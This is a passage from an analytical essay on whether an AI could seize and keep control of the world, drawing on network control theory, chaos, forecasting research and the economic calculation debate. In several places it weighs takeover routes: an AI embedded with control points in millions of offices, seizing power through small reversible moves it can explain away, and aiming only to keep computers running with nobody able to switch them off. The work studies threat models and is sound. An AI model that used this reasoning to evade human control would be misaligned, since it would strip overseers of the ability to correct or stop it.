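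The theorem leaves open whether a machine could acquire a sufficient model of the world. Richens and colleagues argue that training a general agent for the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. Where an agent can't learn this model in advance, they argue, it will have to learn as it goes, at a pace limited by how fast it can interact with its surroundings. This is close to Ball's point about experiments. Drawing on earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt, they also argue that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one, because the agent must know what causes what. Sustained control would require this extra knowledge, since the world will not stay the same for fifty years.

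### Where a controller has to push

Even a controller with a perfect model has to act on the world at particular points. In 2011 the network scientists Yang-Yu Liu and Albert-László Barabási and the control theorist Jean-Jacques Slotine published a way to calculate how many points a controller needs. They represented a system as nodes joined by arrows, each pointing from one node to another that it affects. Each node has a number that changes according to linear equations, so doubling a push doubles its effect. Controlling the network means being able to move all the numbers from any starting values to any chosen values in a finite time. The nodes that need their own independent push are called driver nodes.

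The method depends on what mathematicians call a matching, a set of arrows in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. One finds the largest possible matching and counts its arrows. As *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains, the nodes at which no arrow in the matching ends are the ones that need a push. For a network of N nodes, the minimum number of driver nodes is

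N_D = max(1, N − |M*|)

where |M*| is the number of arrows in the largest matching. The 1 is there because even a network with no unmatched nodes needs a push from somewhere.

A network in which one hub has arrows to nine leaves needs 10 − 1 = 9 driver nodes, because all nine arrows start at the hub and a matching can contain only one of them. The hub reaches every leaf, but it sends the same signal to all of them, so it can't raise one and lower another. To bring each leaf to its own chosen value, a controller must drive the hub and eight of the leaves separately.

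By contrast, a chain of ten nodes, each with an arrow to the next, needs only one driver node, the one at the beginning. No two of its nine arrows share a starting point or an end point, so all nine belong to the matching, which leaves 10 − 9 = 1 driver node. A controller can bring all ten nodes to chosen values at the same moment by sending a suitable series of pushes down the chain.

Liu and colleagues found that the number of driver nodes in a network depends mainly on how many links its various nodes have. Dense networks whose nodes have similar numbers of links need few drivers, and drivers tend not to be hubs (summarised in *Why we live in hierarchies*, 2017). On this definition of control, more interconnection can make a network easier to steer, contrary to what the sceptical argument would suggest, because the links that spread side effects also carry the controller's inputs.

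The definition is demanding, however, because it requires control over every node separately. If the controller of the hub and its leaves needs to control only the leaves' average, pushing the hub is enough. This makes the task easier, just as accepting both 0 and 1 did for the dial's controller. A central bank that wants lower inflation, for example, does not need to set every price.

The counts are also sensitive to small changes in the model. A node's present value often affects its next value, as a bank balance does, and a network diagram shows this as an arrow from the node to itself. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) points out that if every node has such an arrow, those arrows alone form a complete matching and the formula gives one driver, though that one signal may have to be wired to every node. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex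 Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) objects to the 2011 results partly because almost any strongly connected network with self-arrows is controllable in theory from any single node. It also objects that a yes-or-no test doesn't measure how difficult the steering would be.

### What pushing costs

Pasqualetti and colleagues consider a chain of ten nodes in which each link passes on half of what it receives. To move the tenth node by one unit, a controller at the first node must push with a strength of 2⁹, or 512, because the signal halves nine times on the way. Control theorists measure effort by "energy", the squares of the pushes added up over time, so this movement takes 512², or about 262,000 units. Moving the first node by the same amount would require one unit. A single driver node is enough to control this network in theory, but the energy required makes it impractical.

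If the controller can also push the sixth node, every node in the chain is within four links of a push. The greatest strength it needs is then 2⁴, or 16, and the most energy a one-unit change can require falls from about 262,000 units to 256.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, found the same problem in random networks. They generated networks of 100 nodes, chose the smallest possible set of drivers for each, and checked whether a computer could calculate pushes that would bring the network near its target. When the arrows ran about equally often towards better-connected and less-connected nodes, the networks needed the fewest drivers but were also the hardest to steer. In that case, only about one in ten networks with an average of four links per node was controllable in practice, and almost none with averages of six or eight were.

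Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long chains inside the networks. With fewer drivers, each has to act through more nodes, and the energy required grows roughly exponentially with the length of the chain. In a simple chain of more than seven nodes, the calculation could already magnify small errors by a factor of more than a trillion. Even among the networks that were controllable in practice, a few required vastly more energy than the rest. Adding a few extra inputs at well-chosen nodes substantially reduced the energy needed.

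The choice of nodes can matter as much as their number. Lindmark and Altafini (2018), in *Minimum energy control for complex networks*, recommend pushing nodes that influence others strongly but receive little influence themselves. In some networks, this took orders of magnitude less energy than choosing nodes at random. They also found that systems that change slowly when left alone take less energy to steer than fast ones. If the push has a maximum strength, any system that naturally settles back to rest has states the controller can never reach from rest, just as a person leaning on a stiff spring can compress it only so far.

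These energy requirements are a strong reason not to try to control the world from a few points. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove, for a broad class of stable networks, that the energy needed for control grows exponentially with the size of the network if the number of control points stays fixed. But if the control points are a fixed fraction of all the nodes, some networks can grow indefinitely without needing more energy to control. They also show that, with enough control points, the energy for a network made of clusters depends only on how controllable each cluster is and how strongly the clusters affect one another. This is again a form of delegation, and it is again weak where local troubles spread.

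A dictator with one palace and a few loyal ministries is therefore in a poor position. An AI system already working in millions of offices and factories would be in a much better one, because it would have control points close to almost everything. So the theory gives a reason to take Ball's picture of a deeply embedded Claude more seriously than a coup by a newly built machine in one data centre. It doesn't address whether the embedded copies would pursue the same goals.

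### Networks that resist

Energy in these models is a mathematical quantity, and there is no established way to measure the effort of persuading a parliament in the same terms. The equations are also linear, whereas social systems have thresholds and limits. A rumour may have no effect on a bank until it grows slightly and causes a run, and doubling a bribe doesn't double a judge's cooperation. *Why we live in hierarchies* reports that linear models are justified because controllability in nonlinear systems is in many respects structurally similar to that in linear ones. *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks* (2019) disputes this justification. In 2015, Chen and colleagues observed that nobody yet had a general framework for controlling complex nonlinear networks.

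A bigger omission is that the equations leave out resistance and keep the links fixed while the controller acts. People who discover that somebody is steering them can cut links, form new ones, send false reports, or, out of spite, do the opposite of what the controller wants. If the fifth member of a chain that needed one driver stops taking orders, the chain splits in two, and the controller needs another driver beyond the break.

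Resistance also makes control harder, because an intelligent opponent looks for the places where a controller is weak. In Ashby's game, the jolts to the dial were random, so a controller with four responses got it back to 0 half the time. An opponent who knows that the controller can turn the dial only by even numbers will put it on an odd number every time, and the controller will never succeed. Opponents can also attack the controller's information, since a sensor they have learned to fool adds nothing to I(X;C), however many readings it sends.

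But Ashby's law also applies to the controller's opponents. They need a response to each action the controller might take, and they have to notice that action in time. A resistance movement that can block the controller's bank accounts but can't reach its power supply has too few responses, like the earlier controller that could turn the dial only by even numbers.

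## How far complex systems can be predicted, and whether control needs prediction

A controller could have enough responses, good sensors and many ways to intervene, and still not know what an intervention would do. Ball and others think this ignorance would hamper even a superintelligence, because some systems can't be predicted however much thought goes into them. They are right about some systems, and researchers have calculated or measured how far ahead a few forecasts can reach. But control doesn't always require a forecast. For example, a cyclist can ride home without being able to predict where the front wheel will point in ten seconds.

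### Pinball and the growth of small errors

In a chaotic system, a small error grows roughly exponentially. Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023) works through an idealised example in which a player wants a ball to bounce among three disks for as long as possible. The disks each have a radius of 2 cm and stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, with 5 cm between one disk and the next.

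Suppose two balls set off on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different angles, so they leave in slightly different directions. For a disk of radius R, the angle between their new paths is at least 2d/R. When they reach the next disk, a distance L away, the gap between them is at least (2L/R) × d. If L is 2.5 times R, that is five times the original gap, and after N bounces the gap is at least 5ᴺ × d.

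If the gap starts at the width of an atom, about one ten-billionth of a metre, twelve bounces multiply it by 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could strike a disk in the middle while the other missed it. Placing the ball more carefully would not help much, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain.

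Better instruments help little. A camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre allows a useful forecast for about three bounces, and measuring a million times more precisely adds only about eight more. A superintelligence with superb cameras might therefore beat a human at this game for a few bounces, but after that it would also be guessing. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's work, concludes that skills which depend on such predictions have a low ceiling for any intelligence.

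However, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course isn't. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day three years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. They add that in some systems the statistics themselves drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

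Heninger and Johnson also think that chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people precisely and for long. They report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but it is an open question whether the whole brain amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty enough to change people's decisions. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader replies that people already manipulate each other all the time. Much of this manipulation only has to work on average. An advertiser, for example, needs a few more buyers among a million viewers and doesn't need to know which viewers will buy.

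### Rivers on a dry planet

Ball's example of the dry planet involves a different obstacle. A superintelligence has to predict exactly where the water will lie fifty years after rain arrives. Ball believes it can only find out by waiting, because no calculation can reach the answer sooner than nature does.

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome faster than running it. Compound interest is reducible, because a formula gives the balance after fifty years without working out the balance for each earlier year. An irreducible process has no such formula, so finding step 1,000 requires going through the 999 steps before it. Unlike chaos, irreducibility would limit prediction even for someone who knew the starting state perfectly.

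Irreducibility prevents a forecaster from skipping steps, but a fast computer can still take them more quickly than nature does, as weather models do every day. Irreducibility does not by itself mean that one has to wait fifty years. Ball's stronger conclusion depends on the word "exactly". If the course of a river depends on every pebble, a simulation has to include every pebble, and it may well run slower than the planet. He offers this as a judgement rather than a proof.

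Ball deliberately excludes the easier question of roughly where the water might end up. A geologist could answer much of that from the map, since water runs downhill and collects in basins. A government that wants to settle the planet needs roughly this kind of answer, and if it wants a river in a particular valley, it can dig a channel. Ball also accepts that irreducibility doesn't affect every interaction with a complex system.

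### Whether adequate models can exist

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further than Ball. In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), they argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They say that computers can only run mathematical models, while human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism, and has to deal with many other complex systems. They conclude that no machine will match people, let alone rule them, because nobody can model such systems well enough.

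Landgrebe and Smith require a complex system to have seven features, which Simon (2023) lists in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. The system is chaotic, its parts and boundaries change, its parts interact in ways that depend on what they are, and several physical forces act on it at once. A supply of energy keeps it from settling down, its relation to its surroundings keeps shifting, and it is non-ergodic, meaning that averages over many cases don't tell you what will happen to one case over time.

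*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) illustrates that last feature with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round, because one win and one loss together multiply the money by 0.9. After a hundred rounds, players who began with $100 would have about $13,000 on average, because of a few enormous winners, while a typical player would have about 50 cents.

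Their objection to machine learning is similar. A program that learns from past data can be relied on to do well later only if the later data come from the same source with the same statistics, so good performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance in a world that keeps changing. They accept that a computer could simulate a complex system if somebody supplied its equations and starting state, but they argue that nobody will ever be able to do so.

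In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, accepts that present mathematics may be unable to model complex systems fully. But Landgrebe and Smith claim that no future mathematics could do so either, and they give no proof of this comparable to Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rapaport argues that they have shown at most a practical impossibility with current methods.

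He also denies that a machine would need a complete model of the world. People drive cars, hold conversations and run countries with very incomplete models, and models are useful partly because they leave things out. Simon makes the same point about hurricanes. If people can cope with hurricanes, they do so using imperfect computer models, so imperfect models are enough. If they can't, a machine doesn't need to cope with hurricanes to match them.

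I think these replies are stronger than the argument they answer. Having "no guarantee" of success in a changing world doesn't make failure certain, and a system can keep learning as the world changes. Landgrebe and Smith believe that human brains respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If they're right, a group of people using limited AI tools could have the intelligence that Landgrebe and Smith think machines lack, and their argument includes no reason why such a group couldn't control the world.

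### How far weather forecasts reach

Weather is a good place to test these claims, because forecasters can check their predictions against what happened every day. They commonly call a forecast useful as long as its predicted departures from normal conditions have a correlation above 0.6 with the actual ones. By this standard, an AI model that Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained for *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* makes useful forecasts up to about nine days ahead.

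The two-week limit on weather forecasting goes back to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, in whose early computer model errors doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, describe more recent estimates, including one that cutting today's errors in starting conditions by 90% would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. They then use GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, to challenge the limit.

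For 732 starting times in 2020, the researchers ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and worked backwards to find small changes in the starting conditions that would have improved it. Repeating this many times for each forecast cut the average error at ten days by 86%. For a subset of 61 cases, they used more precise arithmetic and adjusted the starting conditions to improve the forecast over 32 days. Those forecasts of air pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days.

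But the method uses the later weather to choose the starting conditions. So it shows that starting conditions with very long useful forecasts exist, at least for GraphCast, but not how anyone could find them in time. Another weather model, Pangu-Weather, gained much less from the same starting conditions. Its error fell by at most 21%, on day four. This suggests that some of the changes to the starting conditions were making up for GraphCast's own faults.

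A follow-up by Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, supports this. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved its forecasts by a similar amount. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. The gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. The two-week limit now looks less firm, but these results include no real-time forecast that beat it.

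The finding by Hassanzadeh and colleagues is more relevant to interconnection because it concerns how much detail a forecaster needs. They used a simplified system with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, representing small disturbances. They trained one AI model on complete data for all 264 variables and another on only the slow variables, sampled a tenth as often. The model with complete data behaved more like the system itself, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

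This is because errors grow fastest in small disturbances. A model that leaves them out can learn their average effect on the large patterns without taking on their errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar effect in four official versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that forecasts in one-day steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the version that uses one-hour steps gives them for only two. A controller that tried to model everything might therefore make worse forecasts of what mattered to it than one that left out most of the detail.

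AI weather models struggle with extremes unlike any in their training data, and a controller trying to last for decades would face events without precedent. The atmosphere is also easier to predict than human behavior in one respect, because it doesn't change in response to forecasts.

### Lives, posts and world events

Predictions about people tend to be worse. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues, describes the Fragile Families Challenge. In it, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families when the children were 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. The teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 American families, from the child's birth to the age of nine. The organisers checked the predictions against answers the teams hadn't seen.

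The organisers scored each prediction so that 0 meant no better than guessing the average and 1 meant perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The result doesn't show how much of the failure came from chance in people's lives and how much from things the survey didn't cover. A system with access to people's messages and bank accounts would have better data than the teams had, but that data might not help it predict a car accident four years away.

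In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Travis Martin, Duncan Watts and colleagues tried to predict how widely Twitter posts would spread, using information about the content, the users and their past success. Their best models explained less than half of the variation. In simulations on an artificial network, they found that even a little uncertainty about each post's appeal sharply reduced how much of the variation any model could explain.

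Justin Cheng, Jure Leskovec and colleagues asked an easier question in *Can cascades be predicted?* (2014). They watched photos on Facebook until people had reshared them a few times, and then predicted whether the number of reshares would double. After five reshares, they were right nearly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who wants to stop rumours could therefore do fairly well by watching which ones start to spread, which takes much less foresight than picking out the dangerous ones before anyone has shared them.

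ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with people on questions about world events whose answers nobody yet knows. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. In October 2025, the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5. It estimated that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

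Much newer models than GPT-4.5 now exist, so that comparison probably understates what AI can do today. But matching the best human forecasters is different from predicting far more than they can, and we can't tell from the score alone how much of the remaining error any forecaster could remove. A small lead would still be valuable in a contest, as Grace's argument about competitive tasks implies. A trader who is right slightly more often than everyone else can become very rich without knowing what the market will do next year.

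### Steering without a forecast

Expert pinball players control the ball without predicting how it will bounce. Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* describes how they catch it on a flipper, hold it still, and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. They keep the ball out of the part of the table where its motion is chaotic as much as they can. A commenter on the LessWrong version wrote that control usually works this way, because it is foolish to get into situations that take genius to survive.

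A controller can also keep acting on a chaotic system and correct errors while they are small. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), the physicists Edward Ott and Celso Grebogi and the mathematician James Yorke showed that this can take very little force. A chaotic system contains many regular patterns that it would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it, but it always drifts away from them. The controller waits until the system comes close to one of these patterns, then nudges it back every time it begins to leave.

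A standard model of an animal population shows the method at work. Let x be this year's population as a fraction of some maximum, and let next year's be

3.9 × x × (1 − x).

From most starting points, the population varies chaotically. But if it is at 0.7436, the balance point, it stays there, because the formula gives 0.7436 again. Near this point, an error grows by a factor of about 1.9 each year and changes sign, so a population of 0.7486 is followed by one of about 0.7340. If a warden raises the 3.9 by just over 1%, to 3.95, for that one year, perhaps by putting out extra food, the error falls from 0.005 to about 0.0002 the next year.

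The warden can keep a chaotic population steady for as long as the nudges continue, without being able to predict how large it would have been ten years later if left alone. The warden only needs to know where the balance point lies, how fast errors grow near it and how the extra food affects the population. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke pointed out that one can learn such things by watching the system, without knowing its equations. Small changes have large effects in this population, so long-range forecasts fail, but small nudges are enough to control it.

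However, the warden's small nudges can hold the population only at patterns it already has, and a severe winter may push it so far from them that the warden has to wait for it to return. A world economy is also far more complex than one population with one adjustable number. Central banks do something comparable when they adjust interest rates, but recessions still happen.

Another way to manage without a forecast is to choose a plan that works in many possible futures. A government that can't predict harvests can store grain, and one that can't predict which power station will fail can build spares. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argued that a capable AI, if asked for a plan, would offer one that didn't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Such plans usually cost more than a plan made for one known future, and they protect only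 against kinds of trouble that somebody has thought of.

### When correction comes too late

Feedback works when the controller notices errors early enough to correct them. If the warden's count of the animals arrives five years late, an error that grows by a factor of 1.9 a year will be about 25 times its original size, and a small correction will no longer be enough. How much foresight a controller needs therefore depends on its delays. A controller that can respond within a day needs to know roughly what will happen in a day, while one whose policy takes thirty years to show results needs a thirty-year forecast or must rely heavily on luck.

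Irreversible steps are harder still, because a system learns the result only after its one chance to use that knowledge. Nobody can recall a pathogen after releasing it, or carry out a surprise attack on the same enemy twice. A failed attempt to seize power would also be irreversible if it led governments to shut down the attacker's computers. So a system may need more foresight to take control than to keep it, unless it can take control through small moves that it can reverse or explain away.

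Opponents can also disrupt control that relies on feedback. In the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one participant noted that someone who knows a chaotic system precisely could steer it with very weak pushes. Another replied that the steering has to continue, because a chaotic system soon departs from the intended course once contact is lost. The second participant added that rivals who watch more closely and react faster can cancel each push with much less intelligence than planning it required, and can make themselves unpredictable by basing decisions on random numbers.

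Randomness can protect against a superior forecaster. If guards draw lots each night to decide which of two roads a convoy takes, no amount of intelligence will reveal the road before the draw. But a rival with enough soldiers can block both roads. Unpredictability protects the weaker side best when the stronger side can't cover every possibility.

People, unlike the weather, can also corrupt the measurements a controller relies on. Landgrebe and Smith use Goodhart's law to criticize AI benchmarks, but the economist Charles Goodhart's original observation was about control. He noted that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them to steer. Similarly, if a ruler rewards districts for reporting few protests, they will soon report few protests, however many occur. The ruler can send inspectors, but the districts can learn to deceive them.

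Delays slow learning as well as correction. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lists five limits on the benefits of extra intelligence. Things in the outside world, such as cells, animals and machines, take time to respond however fast the experimenter thinks. Some fields lack data. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can today. Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people slow things down, and the laws of physics can't be changed.

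The first of these is closest to Ball's argument. Ball favours automated laboratories that run thousands of experiments in parallel, which would help when the experiments are short and independent of one another. They would help much less with a trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years. Ten thousand laboratories could test ten thousand drugs at once, but each trial would still take five years, and a second trial that depended on the results would take another five.

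Amodei still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and thinks intelligence will gradually find ways around many of the other limits, for example by designing experiments that need fewer steps. A hostile system might also ignore some of the human constraints on his list, such as the rules that protect patients in clinical trials. It would have more trouble speeding up experiments on whole societies. A ruler who changes what schools teach six-year-olds, hoping to produce loyal adults, has to wait more than a decade to find out whether it worked.

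## Whether dispersed knowledge can be gathered in one place

Even a controller that could manage without forecasts would need facts about the present, such as which factory has idle machines and which supplier is about to go bankrupt. These facts are spread among millions of people, most of whom have no reason to share them with a system seeking control. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a central authority could gather such knowledge well enough to run an economy, and some writers now apply the same argument to AI.

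*Fear Not Malevolent AI Robots*, a commentary from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, draws a conclusion about AI directly from economics. It argues that a hostile superintelligence could not dominate people because nobody can capture and assess the information behind countless millions of separate economic decisions. But no government has had all that information, and some have dominated a great many people. How much of the knowledge a system could gather is therefore a separate question from how much it would need for control.

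### Prices and planners

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) by asking how a socialist state that owned every factory, mine and machine would decide what to do with them. He accepted that people in such a state could still trade their rations. If smokers regularly swap one cigar for five cigarettes, the authorities can see how much smokers value each. But nobody trades blast furnaces or railway wagons, because the state owns them all, so they have no prices.

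Without such prices, planners can't compare costs. Suppose they can build a bridge from either 1,000 tonnes of steel or 5,000 tonnes of concrete. They can't tell from the tonnages which material other builders need more urgently, but market prices would give them a good idea.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. Jacek Kochanowicz describes the scheme in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. The board sets a price for each input, and factory managers must minimize their costs at those prices. The board raises the price of steel if it runs short and lowers it if it piles up. This is feedback control, like a thermostat's, and it doesn't require a model of the whole economy. Hayek objected that the board would need a great many inspectors to check whether managers had chosen the cheapest methods,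 and he doubted that managers would have good reasons to be honest.

Hayek (1945) made his more famous objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but argued that an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a good manager knows which machine is standing idle this week. Statistics omit such details because they lump together items that differ in place and quality. A national total for coal, for example, doesn't show where the coal is or how much of it is wet.

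Hayek concluded that planners have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs to know about the rest of the world from prices. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. People who use tin then buy less of it, most without ever learning why it became scarce.

Hayek's argument is awkward for anyone who uses it to defend the claim that interconnection prevents lasting control. He accepts the claim's first premise, since he thinks almost any event in the world might affect a local decision. But he shows that people can act sensibly without a model of the whole world, because prices summarize what they need to know. A system seeking control can use the same prices. If it has the money to buy enough tin, the higher price will make thousands of strangers use less. The system will then have redirected much of the world's tin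 without knowing where it came from or gathering anyone's knowledge.

However, a system can use money to direct only what people are willing to sell, and it may not want to depend on markets it doesn't control. To replace markets, it would have to collect the facts, calculate a plan from them, acquire skills that people can't put into words, and cope with some knowledge not existing until somebody has tried something. Faster computers directly help only with the calculation.

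### Collecting the facts

Some of Hayek's examples are out of date. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, point out that a local shopkeeper once knew much better than a distant executive which lorries would travel half empty or which customer loved peppermint ice cream. Today the executive may know better. Walmart's headquarters, for example, analyses detailed sales data from its shops. The number of records about individuals has also grown. Helbing (2015), in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, estimated that there were 3,000 to 5,000 records on almost everyone in the industrialised world.

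A large collection of data can still mislead its owner. Helbing gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which used internet searches to estimate how many people had flu. It made poor predictions, partly because advertisements affected what people searched for and Google kept changing its search algorithms. He also argues that data about the past are usually bad at predicting fundamental changes in a society, which are the changes a ruler most needs to foresee.

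Factory managers can also hide spare capacity to avoid higher targets, just as districts can hide protests from a ruler. Better sensors would make some of this harder, since a camera at the gate can count the lorries leaving. But they would be much less useful for finding out whether the engineers could have produced more.

### Calculating a plan

In the 1960s, Lange called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age and suggested that a computer could solve its equations in less than half a second. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) estimates how long the computation would really take, assuming planners had complete and honest data.

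He used linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of products when resources are limited and doubling the inputs doubles the output. A small example is deciding how many towels and how many nappies to make from a given supply of cotton. With the best methods he knew of, the computing time grows roughly as n³·⁵, where n is the number of quantities to choose. Twice as many quantities therefore take about 11 times as long, and a thousand times as many take about 30 billion times as long.

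The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 million quantities in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan has to count the same product in different places as different products. With only a thousand places, there are 12 billion quantities, and computing a single plan would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

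If the thousand places had nothing to do with one another, the same computer could plan each in a second and finish in about 17 minutes. Almost all of the thousand years therefore comes from the connections between places, and this is the clearest support economics offers for the claim about interconnection. Shalizi doubts that planners could separate the parts of a real economy because, for example, all production draws on the same limited supply of labour. He adds that accepting a slightly worse plan would save very little time. As far as anyone knows, calculating only the best prices and leaving the rest to firms is also as hard as calculating the whole plan.

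But his figure describes one desktop machine in 2012, and he didn't present it as a permanent limit. He estimated that 35 doublings of computing speed would offset the factor of 30 billion, which would take about half a century at the traditional pace. If the plan needed a million times as many quantities instead of a thousand times as many, the necessary doublings would take just over a century.

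Real economies are harder to plan than this, because many costs are fixed. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway even if nobody boards, and planners can't schedule half a flight. No general method solves large problems of this kind quickly. But Shalizi notes that the theorems showing that markets reach the best result also fail when there are fixed costs. A controller could accept a plan that was far from optimal, as people already do with markets.

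It could also ignore many of the connections and let separate computers each plan their own part, using prices or stock levels to roughly coordinate them. Shalizi calls this a "desperately crude hack" and observes that each computer would then be much like a firm. If these firms had different owners with different goals, the result would be an ordinary market that nobody controlled. But if they all served one set of goals, they would still be a single system with an internal market.

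A commentary on a University at Buffalo website argues that an AI could not plan an economy because it would have to model all the other AIs in it, including their models of one another. That conclusion is too strong, since traders already guess what other traders are guessing, and some do well without fully working it out. The difficulty is serious when rivals own the other AIs and want to surprise the planner, but it mostly disappears if the planner owns them and can inspect their plans.

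Planners also need a goal for the calculation, so they have to decide how many nappies a towel is worth and do the same for millions of other goods. Shalizi argues that a dictator can't solve this by decree, because one person has no real preferences about most of those goods. A firm avoids the problem by pursuing profit and ignoring nearly everything else.

A controller with narrow aims could avoid the problem in the same way. If it wants only plenty of electricity and computers, and nobody able to switch them off, it doesn't need to compare towels with nappies and can leave that to shopkeepers. The problem is worst for a planner that wants to give everyone what they need, so unfortunately a selfish controller has an easier job than a kind one.

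### Skills that people can't explain

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to explain how. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* uses this idea of tacit knowledge to argue that no AI could replace markets. In its main example, a bank manager senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved last year, but she couldn't list all these cues.

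Cosmos Institute admits that self-driving cars now have a skill that Polanyi thought could never be taught through theory. But it regards driving as mostly seeing and moving, whereas the bank manager has to interpret another person's intentions. It adds that a training set contains only what somebody decided to record. An AI can't learn from the handshake if the records include only the conversation and the accounts.

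By contrast, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is already extracting such skills from people. In their view, a model can study recordings of experts at work and pick up habits that the experts never put into words.

The essay's argument has a gap, because a bank only needs a machine that predicts who will repay about as well as the manager does, even if it doesn't experience the meeting as she does. A bank could test whether a model trained on recordings can do this by comparing its predictions with hers and waiting to see who defaults. The essay reports no such test. Even a model that passed might become less accurate once borrowers learned which signals it used and changed their behaviour to suit, as Goodhart's law suggests.

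A controller might also be able to use tacit knowledge without extracting it. Ball gives TSMC as an example of a firm whose knowledge no one person holds. Its chief executive still decides where to build the next factory. Anyone with authority over the firm could use its knowledge as long as the engineers cooperated.

A new owner would depend heavily on the engineers' cooperation. Engineers who hated the owner could resign, work slowly or make mistakes that only another engineer would notice. Their tacit knowledge therefore gives them bargaining power, and the owner has to pay, persuade or frighten them. They would lose much of this power if AI systems could learn the work by watching them do it.

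### Knowledge that comes from trying

Some knowledge can't be gathered because nobody has it yet. A Cosmos Institute essay describes how Akio Morita, a co-founder of Sony, launched the Walkman in 1979 even though the company's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. He had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach. Customers had never used anything like a Walkman, so they couldn't say how much they would want one. The essay concludes that no amount of data about their stated wishes would have been enough to predict the demand, because the product partly created it.

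The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) similarly reads Hayek as concerned with how societies create information as well as how they use it. He thinks even an all-powerful language model could not deal with knowledge that by its nature never enters statistics.

This is a good objection to a planner who calculates everything in advance and then sends out orders, but a weaker one to a controller that experiments. A central system could launch a thousand products in a thousand towns and see which ones sold. Sony was also a large company, and Morita overruled nearly everyone else in it, so the Walkman is poor evidence for dispersed decision-making inside the firm.

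Sony's customers, though, were free not to buy the Walkman. If a ruler orders everybody to buy a product, high sales don't show that people want it. A ruler would also lose the experiments it thought too foolish to try, some of which would have worked. It could allow a few of them, but it would have to let people use its resources for things it considered mistakes, and it might tolerate that less in politics than in consumer products.

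### A model of centre and branches

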